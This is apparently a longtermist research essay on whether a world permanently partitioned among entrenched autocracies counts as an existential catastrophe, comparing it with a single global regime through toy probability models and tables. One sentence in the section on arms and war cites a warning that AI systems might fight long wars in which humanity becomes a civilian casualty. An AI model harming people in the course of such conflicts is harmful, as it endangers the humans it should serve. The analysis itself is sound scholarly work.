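The loss could be serious even if every settlement were free, because some rules are useful only if everyone keeps them. Suppose almost everybody wants to ban a weapon that could destroy whole star systems, and each independent settlement has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. With 100 settlements, the chance that they all comply is about 37 per cent. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000.

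In this example the division is permanent, but the values may stay open. World (a) has a fixed doctrine, but its division could end if one superstate conquered the others. World (b) has both a permanent division and fixed values if its border is impregnable and its rulers will never merge. A permanent partition among autocracies thus combines two lock-ins that could occur separately, and the fixed values, rather than the division, make it a permanent tyranny.

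### From lock-in to existential catastrophe

Lock-in can be good. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. A partition between two liberal democracies that would never change their constitutions might also be a global value lock-in. A partition is an existential catastrophe only if it also destroys most of the value the future could have had.

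*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is both global, affecting all of humankind, and terminal, killing its victims or permanently crippling their prospects. Bostrom gives permanent enslavement as an example of a terminal outcome that may be only local. Each autocracy in a partition would permanently enslave its own population. If the autocracies together covered the whole Earth, these local outcomes would add up to a global one, even though no single regime had caused it.

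Bostrom also divides existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into something more advanced. In a "shriek", humanity becomes more advanced but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

A partition could lead to any of Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe. His example of a crunch is a misguided world government that stops progress, but he adds that other stable arrangements might also stop it permanently. Orwell's three stagnant superstates would be one such arrangement. If the regimes kept advancing but used their technology only to serve their rulers' doctrines, the result would be a shriek, although Bostrom's own example is a single global regime. A race between them to settle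 space could become a whimper, because it would favour whoever spent everything on sending out more probes. Two evenly matched rivals with advanced nanotechnology might each have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis, which could lead to a bang.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, or "getting locked into a bad set of futures". One form is an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible state with little or no value. Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, most people mistakenly want the world they have. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it, but people can't coordinate to change it. An EA Forum entry on dystopias suggests North Korea as a possible real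 example of the enforced type. North Korea is not an existential catastrophe, since most of humanity lives elsewhere, but three such states that together covered the whole world would be.

A partition can belong to more than one of Ord's types. It would be enforced within each border, or desired if the regime had designed its subjects to love it. The arrangement as a whole might be undesired even by the rulers, if they would all rather disarm but none dared to go first. The ruler of a single world regime, by contrast, would at least have the world they wanted.

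"Potential" is hard to apply when there is still some hope of recovery. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It would be odd to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but also odd to call it one if people later escaped. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

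Greaves (2023) gives a more exact definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The value of humanity's future is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a set fraction of that value. Greaves thinks the fraction could reasonably be 90 per cent or 50 per cent. A regime under which most lives were worse than not existing would cause a loss of more than 100 per cent.

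The table applies these definitions to the four test worlds, assuming that every autocracy has fixed its values permanently and that its rule is worth little.

| World | Global value lock-in | Global and terminal (Bostrom) | Unrecoverable dystopia (Ord) | Loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Three rival superstates, similar doctrine | Yes | Yes, a crunch if they stagnate | Yes | Yes |
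| (b) Two regimes, opposed doctrines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (c) One dominant regime with clients | Yes | Yes, most likely a shriek or a crunch | Yes, usually enforced | Yes |
| (d) Several autocracies and a free region | No, while the free region is powerful and open to change | Terminal, but not strictly global | Only in the autocracies, unless the free region falls | Depends on the free region's share and prospects |

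Greaves's examples of dictatorship all have one regime ruling the world, and a partition raises two problems that they don't. The first is that it may happen in stages. Suppose three regions each hold a third of the future's expected value, and autocracies take over one region at a time, unpredictably, destroying all its value. The first takeover destroys a third of the remaining value, the second destroys half, and the last destroys all of it. If an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of the remaining value, only the last takeover is one, even though all three did the same damage. If the first takeover made the others very likely, most of the expected loss would come with the first instead. It seems better to treat the whole division of the world as one event, much as historians treat a war of many battles as one event.

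The other problem is knowing whether the catastrophe has happened. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and its subjects hope to overthrow it, but the inner circle knows that its AI has made this impossible. Greaves is inclined to say that the takeover is the catastrophe, and that a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it. In a partition, even the rulers might not notice when the last real chance of change disappeared, because whether a border is permanent depends partly on the other side's hidden forces and on weapons that nobody has invented yet.

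### Conquest, escape and variety

A partition may still seem less final than a world dictatorship. One regime might conquer another, people might escape across a border, and the world would at least contain more than one way of life.

Conquest offers hope only if the conqueror might be better than the regime it defeats. Germany and Japan became freer after 1945 because democracies occupied much of their territory. In worlds (a) and (b), the only possible conquerors are other entrenched autocracies, so a regime's defeat would replace one fixed doctrine with another, and permanent borders would prevent even that.

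The definition by expected value can apply even if no border or doctrine is completely certain to last, because a small chance of recovery restores only a small part of the value. Suppose an open future is worth 100 and a future under entrenched autocracies is worth 5. With a 1 per cent chance of recovery, the figure in Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", the expected value is just under 6, a loss of about 94 per cent. The chance of recovery would have to be above 5 per cent to bring the loss below 90 per cent, and above 47 per cent to bring it below half.

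Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two catastrophes if the world first fell under such a regime and then lost its remaining chance of escape, because each event would destroy most of the expected value remaining at the time. If some regime still had a real chance of being reformed and then liberating its neighbours, an invention that made all borders impregnable might therefore be the second catastrophe, even though it would bring permanent peace.

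Escape limited tyranny in the last century. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before it closed the border in Berlin in 1961. Only a few thousand got across the Berlin Wall in the next 28 years, even though its guards were human and some of them escaped too. Machine guards would be harder to evade and would not defect. A digital mind could leave only if someone transmitted it, and the regime would control the equipment. Some regimes might let their people go, but in worlds (a) and (b) the emigrants could go only to another entrenched autocracy. Moving could make a great difference to them, particularly if the other autocracy was less cruel, but the world would still have the same few sets of values.

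Variety is the best of the three reasons for hope, because it survives when borders are fixed and exits are closed. Two permanent regimes give the world two chances of decent values. If one regime in world (b) turned out to be benevolent and let its half of the world flourish, half of the value might survive. The partition would still be a global value lock-in, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires losing more than half of the value. This is a reason to doubt that every partition is a catastrophe, but it doesn't justify ignoring partitions, since the ruler of a single global regime might also turn out to be benevolent.

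World (a) has less of this variety than you would expect from three governments. If all three enforce nearly the same doctrine, they will probably be bad in the same way.

### A surviving free region

World (d) is harder to classify because some of its people can still change their government and their views. As long as the free region remains powerful, it might adopt values well outside the autocracies' set, so global value lock-in has not happened. A narrower lock-in has happened, because the values of most of the world may already be settled.

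The answer depends largely on what "powerful" means, and *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't give a threshold. A free country with a tenth of the world's resources and an unbeatable defence could keep its values open forever and would surely be powerful enough to matter, but a free city that survived only because its neighbours hadn't bothered to take it would not.

Bostrom's definition is also unclear here. The harm in world (d) is local in scope, because it does not reach the people of the free region. But Bostrom also describes an existential risk as one that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and losing nine tenths of the world to tyranny could do that. The two descriptions, which agree when a disaster affects everyone, can conflict when it affects most people but not all.

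Ord's definition depends on how much the free region can still achieve. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential", and they give different answers for world (d). If potential is the value of the best future still possible, world (d) has lost almost nothing, because the free region might one day liberate everyone else. But on this reading even extinction destroys nothing, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. If potential is what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible, even worlds (a) and (b) have lost little, because the rulers could resign. Greaves rejects both meanings for reasons like these. If potential is instead expected value, the classification of world (d) depends on the free region's share of the future and its chances of keeping or enlarging that share.

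That share could be very different from its share of the Earth if settlers in space can keep whatever they reach first. A free region with a tenth of the world's population could end up with most of the future by launching early, or with nothing if the autocracies stopped it from launching. Whether world (d) was an existential catastrophe would therefore depend more on the free region's ability to launch than on how much territory it held on Earth.

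The free region would also have to survive, and even a small risk would eventually end it unless the risk kept shrinking. If the region had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of being conquered or becoming an entrenched autocracy, it would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically none of lasting 100,000. If the region did not last, World (d) would be an early stage of a partition without a free region.

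The free region could avoid this by making its openness permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Loyal AI systems could prevent coups and defend the border but let the winner of an election take power. If that worked, the danger might shrink each century, and world (d) could last. The free region would need some of the technology that the autocracies used to entrench themselves, and a design mistake could turn the region into another autocracy.

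A free people might also stop changing because it had thought carefully and found no reason to change. The authors admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a society that settled its views after careful thought from one that rashly fixed its first guess. If the free region settled its views through careful thought, world (d) would become a global value lock-in even though no one had become less free.

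World (d) can fail to count as an existential catastrophe even if most of the future's value has gone. Suppose four regions each hold a quarter of the expected value, and autocracies destroy the value of three of them one after another, again unpredictably. The successive losses are 25, 33 and 50 per cent of the value remaining before each takeover. None is more than half, so no single takeover would be an existential catastrophe by that standard, but together they would destroy three quarters of the value.

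### What the published probabilities count

Bryan Caplan gives the best-known estimate, a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. On Econlib (2008), he quotes this estimate from his chapter on totalitarianism and writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

Caplan's estimate leaves out partitions. If Orwell's three superstates took over the world in 2050 and lasted for a million years, the event he was estimating would not have happened. But the estimate is also too broad to measure lock-in, because it would include a world government that fell after 1,500 years and gave way to free countries.

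Caplan also gave conditional estimates, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. If these were the only two possibilities, an overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance that the world unites, and nearly all the risk would come from unification. In most partitions the number of countries falls to two or three, an intermediate case for which Caplan gives no figure. The 0.1 per cent figure is no reassurance about partitions either, because it measures the chance that a divided world comes under one totalitarian government, not how many of its governments will be totalitarian.

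80,000 Hours makes its own rough estimate for about the next century by multiplying three chances:

- 25 per cent that technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible
- 25 per cent that some leader or group tries to use it
- 5 per cent that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3 per cent, which the organisation describes as highly uncertain and summarises as below 1 per cent. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile defined stable totalitarianism as a global regime. The later version broadens this to a regime that dominates all or a substantial part of the world. It lists a route called "one country is lost", in which a large country becomes permanently totalitarian with technology that it may have bought, copied or stolen. A regime can follow that route without a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the calculation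 appears to leave this case out. It leaves out most partitions for the same reason, since regimes that divide the world usually could not defeat each other.

The third factor has a large effect on the result. Someone who is now certain that AI will make entrenchment possible could raise the first factor to 100 per cent, and the total would still be only 1.25 per cent. If the first two factors kept their original values but a ruler needed only to become secure at home, the third factor might be 40 per cent instead of 5, and the total would be 2.5 per cent. The 40 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows how much requiring victory over rivals lowers the estimate.

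David Althaus, who has written about the long-term dangers of malevolent leaders, comes closer to estimating the risk from a divided world. Responding to the 80,000 Hours article, Althaus agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future, but thinks one is considerably more likely to control a non-trivial fraction. (Althaus quotes the article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure it now gives.) The article predicts that other countries would resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus is less sure, because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of the world's output, and a naive projection would give them the same share of the future. Althaus thinks such an arrangement may well persist, depending on the balance between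 attack and defence and on how much other countries would sacrifice to end it.

Althaus's only figure for this is "perhaps even more than 1%", and it covers a narrower event than a partition. The regime must be totalitarian or fanatical, control a non-trivial fraction of the universe, and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. This excludes two mild but permanent autocracies that divide the world, but includes a single cruel regime in an otherwise free galaxy.

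Anyone who included partitions in an estimate would have to specify whether it also included world (d), because the difference can be very large. Suppose three great powers each have a 20 per cent chance of becoming entrenched autocracies. If the chances are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one does, but only a 0.8 per cent chance that all three do and leave no free power. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since a method of entrenchment that worked in one country could spread to the others. In the extreme case where either all three become autocracies or none does, both probabilities are 20 per cent.

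## How much a partition would lose compared with a single regime

A definition with a threshold of half doesn't distinguish a future that loses 51 per cent of its value from one that loses everything. It is therefore poorly suited to comparing a partition with a single regime, because a world with several rulers is more likely to lose some of its value but not all. If one ruler in five turned out to be decent, for example, a fifth of the world might go well.

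### The argument against all-or-nothing counting

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise a rule that Bostrom named Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule would work well if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or close to a very high value, and if no action could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy.

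They give an example in which advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, and so make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. To compare the two effects, they split the change in expected value into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

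Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the world government, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the average values of the future if the world avoids it. A catastrophe counts as zero. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5, so the world government makes things worse by 4. It is still the better choice under Maxipok, because that rule counts only the first part. A merger between rival autocracies could involve the same trade-off, since it would end the risk of war between them but put every region under one set of values.

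MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing in Dichotomy. One is that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might keep improving until it reached 90 per cent. An obvious counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. A subtler version of the argument is that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral aims. But those aims might be mistaken. For example, a ruler could fill a spare galaxy with temples to a god.

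The second reason is that there might be a low limit to how good a future can be, so that a happy, free society of a hundred billion people would come close to it. One tolerable regime could then secure nearly all the possible value, provided that the badness of the other regimes also had a limit. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that it does, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad.

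The third reason is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. They are agnostic about this, but point out that even if it were true, Dichotomy would not follow if several groups divided the universe. If one group made the best use of its share and the rest did not, the future could have any value from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the size of that share. The possibility of partition is one of their two general arguments against Dichotomy. The other is that someone unsure which picture of value is right should expect a spread of outcomes rather than two clusters.

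The best defence of keeping a threshold comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a comment on the EA Forum summary of the article *Against Maxipok*. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and Cotton-Barratt thinks people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10 per cent of the value that was possible without them. Another reader of the article adds that a threshold is easier to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

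These are good reasons to use a threshold in treaties and public warnings. They don't help compare one regime with several, because Cotton-Barratt accepts that "most" allows exceptions, and the one he mentions is a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

### Five regimes instead of one

Suppose that any entrenched regime has a 10 per cent chance of tolerable values. If they are tolerable, its part of the world is worth as much as it would have been in an open future. Otherwise that part is worth nothing. A single global regime then has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no part of the world tolerable.

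Five equal regimes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, give the following results:

| Tolerable regimes | Chance | Tolerable share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | None |
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100% |

If each regime has an independent 10 per cent chance of being tolerable, dividing the world equally among five regimes instead of leaving it under one lowers the chance that no part of it is tolerable from 90 to 59 per cent. The expected tolerable share is still 10 per cent, because each of the five regimes contributes 2 percentage points. If value is proportional to the tolerable share, the partition therefore loses as much on average as the single regime.

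Defining catastrophe by a threshold hides this equality, and the choice of threshold determines which world looks safer. If catastrophe means losing more than 90 per cent of the value, the five regimes avoid it 41 per cent of the time and the single regime 10 per cent of the time. If it means losing more than half, the partition avoids it less than 1 per cent of the time, because at least three of the five regimes must be tolerable, while the single regime still avoids it 10 per cent of the time.

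The partition does better on average if the first tolerable region matters more than later ones. Someone might, for example, care most that a free and happy civilisation exists somewhere. If value is the square root of the tolerable share, the expected value is about 20 per cent with five regimes and still 10 per cent with one.

If a good future requires the whole world to be well run, the partition is far worse than a single regime. The chance that all five regimes are tolerable is 1 in 100,000, while the chance that a single regime is tolerable is 1 in 10. This requirement would be right if one cruel region could do enough harm to outweigh everything good elsewhere, or if one reckless regime could ruin the others' territory.

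The weakest assumption here is that the regimes are independent. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If the struggle for power selects the same kind of person everywhere, the five regimes will all be alike, and the chance that none is tolerable returns to 90 per cent. If there is an even chance that the five are all alike and an even chance that they are independent, the chance that none is tolerable is about 75 per cent. Rulers who rose in different ways, one through an army and another through an AI company, might differ more than rulers who all rose through armies.

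Having five autocrats instead of one would also add little moral diversity. *AGI and World Government* measures this diversity in factors of ten, and counts eight of them between one person in charge and a hundred million people with a say. Going from one autocrat to five is less than a single factor of ten.

### Trade between rulers

This section has so far treated the value of each regime's share as fixed, but rulers who want different things can trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes one group that wants a pleasant, familiar society and another that wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists and people who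 want to reduce wild-animal suffering settle on measures that interfere with nature as little as possible. Each side gets a value of 60 for certain, compared with an expected 50 from a winner-take-all contest.

A partition has an advantage over a single dictatorship in that its rulers can trade with each other. Trade could help most when one of the five rulers is decent and the others are indifferent to their subjects rather than cruel. Suppose each regime has 100 units of resources, and each of the four indifferent rulers would treat its subjects well in return for 2 units. The deal would raise the value of each of their regions from 0 to 50. The decent ruler would give up 8 units and keep 92, so the world would be worth 292 out of 500 instead of 100. The deal would need an enforcer, since the four could otherwise take the resources and change nothing.

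That is close to the most favourable case. Trade gives rulers more of what they want, and if nobody with power wants anything good, trade may only produce worthless things more efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect few gains from trade between people who always want more resources and have one very specific use for them. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods. Three superstates with nearly the same doctrine could therefore be worse trading partners than two regimes with nothing in common.

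A small number of rulers also limits the gains from a deal between them. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) points out that if two equal parties always want more, even a perfect deal can only double what each gets. By the same reasoning, each of five equal rulers can get at most five times as much.

The same article describes a kind of trade that works much better with large numbers of people. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times more about filling it with copies of themselves than about a good that everyone values a little, such as new civilisations of happy people. If they all agree to use their galaxies for the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, each worth a thousandth as much to them. All of them are then a thousand times better off by their own standards. Five autocrats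 with the same preferences would refuse, because each would get only five galaxies of the shared good, worth a two-hundredth of what they gave up. They would agree only if each valued the shared good at least a fifth as much as a private project.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* reaches a similar result with a model of how people might divide distant galaxies. Most powerful people in the model care little about distant space and give it up for little in return. A few want to fill it with flourishing beings, and a few rivals want it for something incompatible. If 1 person in 10,000 belongs to each of these two groups, the future's expected value is 0.01 per cent of what is possible with one powerful person, 0.05 per cent with five, and about 43 per cent with 10,000. The article's models together suggest that the ideal number of powerful people is between 10,000 and a million,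 but its author thinks the true figure is probably higher, partly because the models leave out other reasons to spread power. The article also warns that the range depends heavily on guesses about how rare good people are. Even so, the models suggest that the outcome with five autocrats would be much closer to the outcome with one than to that of a society that shares power widely.

### Threats, cruelty and the worst outcomes

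A ruler who cares about another ruler's subjects can trade resources for their better treatment, but a rival can also exploit that concern. *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. An autocrat with billions of artificial minds could threaten to mistreat them unless a kinder neighbour did the same. The kinder ruler would be less willing to threaten back and might lose most of its resources without anyone carrying out a threat.

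Threats that rulers do carry out could be worse still. If a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 20 times as much harm as a unit well spent does good, regimes that spend 1 per cent of the world's resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good done by a tolerable regime that controls a fifth of the world.

Partition makes it more likely that a sadist rules some part of the world, but less likely that sadists rule all of it. Suppose each ruler has an independent 2 per cent chance of being a sadist who would torture people for pleasure. With five rulers, the chance that at least one is a sadist is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single ruler. But the chance that sadists control the whole world falls from 2 per cent to about 3 in a billion. The expected share of the world under sadists is 2 per cent in both cases. Someone who thinks organised torture in any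 region is an unbearable loss should therefore prefer the single regime, while someone who mainly fears a world ruled entirely by sadists should prefer the partition.

A lone ruler may be surrounded by people and machines that agree with everything the ruler believes, while a ruler with equals can't silence all criticism. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, so five rulers would provide some of it, if they talked to one another at all. A single regime might, however, create less suffering deliberately. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that the future will contain huge numbers of lives not worth living, because people in such a state could choose to die, though an entrenched autocrat might not allow that. The reader makes an exception for suffering that somebody creates to put pressure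 on people who care about it, and a ruler without rivals would have little reason to do this.

Division seems to make worldwide cruelty less likely but at least some cruelty more likely. The possibility of threats is a reason to fear an unregulated partition more than one under a treaty that forbids them. That judgement is tentative. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and they are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They add that others hesitate to publish on the subject because learning about it can make threats more likely.

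### Arms, war and unclaimed space

A partition is worse than the five-regime example suggests because its regimes must stay permanently armed against each other, while a single regime would need far fewer weapons. If every regime must spend a fifth of its output on deterring the others, a tolerable regime can use only four fifths of its resources well, and the expected value of the partition falls from 10 per cent to 8.

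Five regimes might also fight a war that killed everyone. A 5 per cent chance of this before the borders became safe would lower the expected value from 8 per cent to 7.6. The fall is small because the future under partition would already have lost most of its value. War could also do lasting damage without killing everyone. *The Polarity Problem* warns that AI systems might fight long, ineffectual wars in which humanity became a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems were on humanity's side.

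Unclaimed space could matter more than either. Five regimes with equal shares of the Earth need not get equal shares of the stars, and if star systems are easy to defend, the first division may be permanent. If one of the five ended up with 99 per cent of everything, the partition would make almost no difference, since the chance that less than a hundredth of the future is tolerable would be about 90 per cent, the same as with a single regime.

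A very unequal division is quite possible. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether America could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond by jamming signals, hacking, or attacking launch sites.

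An unequal division doesn't change the expected tolerable share as long as the winner is as likely as the losers to have tolerable values. But a race might favour rulers who skip safety tests or are willing to strike first. If such rulers had a 5 per cent chance of tolerable values instead of 10, and took nearly all of space, the expected share would fall by about half.

A threshold can also hide improvements. If negotiators raised a tolerable regime's share of space from 20 to 25 per cent, they would add a twentieth of the future's possible value, yet both outcomes would count as existential catastrophes under a definition that requires a loss of more than half of that value. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Either measure could do a lot of good without changing the probability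 of existential catastrophe.

### A worked tally

Estimating the total loss requires the probability of each kind of world and the share of value it would lose. All the inputs in this table are invented to show the method.

| How the world ends up | Chance | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single regime | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Partition of the whole world | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
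| Partition beside a free region | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Total | 10% | | 7.2% |

The losses are shares of what the future would be worth if none of these things happened. The estimated loss of 80 per cent for a full partition is based on the assumption that trade and a greater variety of rulers do more good than arming and threats do harm. A pessimist might put the loss at 95 per cent.

The risk is 2 per cent if we count only a single global regime, as Caplan's estimate does, and 10 per cent if we count all three outcomes. The single regime accounts for only a quarter of the expected loss, which is 7.2 per cent of the future's value.

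The total probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how large a loss counts as one. If the threshold is a loss of more than half, all three outcomes count. If it is more than 70 per cent, the partition beside a free region drops out and the total is 5 per cent. If it is more than 90 per cent, no outcome counts and the total is zero, although the expected loss is still 7.2 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi would give priority to any event where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent. The expected loss from each of the three outcomes is at least 18 times that much, though nobody could hope to prevent all of it.

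With numbers like these, it is more useful to find out how likely partitions are than exactly how bad they would be. If the pessimist is right that a full partition loses 95 per cent, the tally's total rises from 7.2 to 7.65 per cent. It rises to 9.6 per cent if a full partition is twice as likely as the table assumes.

### Counting each future once

The three probabilities can be added together only if no future appears in more than one row. Double counting is easy because a partition may later become a single regime. One researcher might estimate a 4 per cent chance that a full partition ever forms, and another a 2 per cent chance that the world ends up under one regime. If a quarter of the partitions end in conquest or merger, both estimates include the same 1 per cent. They add up to 6 per cent, but the chance of either outcome is only 5 per cent. The double counting would also raise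 the expected loss from 7.2 to 8 per cent.

The solution is to sort futures by their final state. Partitions that end in conquest or merger go in the row for a single regime, which leaves the table's 3 per cent for full partitions. A partition beside a free region moves to one of the other rows if the free region falls, and leaves the table if the free region liberates its neighbours.

If a partition ends in a war that kills everyone, the outcome counts as extinction. An overall estimate of existential risk probably already includes extinction by war, so the 80 per cent loss for a full partition should exclude that risk.

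Sorting futures by their final state works when that state lasts much longer than the ones before it. A partition that lasts a thousand years before one regime rules for a billion counts as a single regime. If a partition covered half of the future's value and a single regime covered the other half, the fair estimate of the loss would be the average of the two, 85 per cent, and that future would still appear only once in the table.
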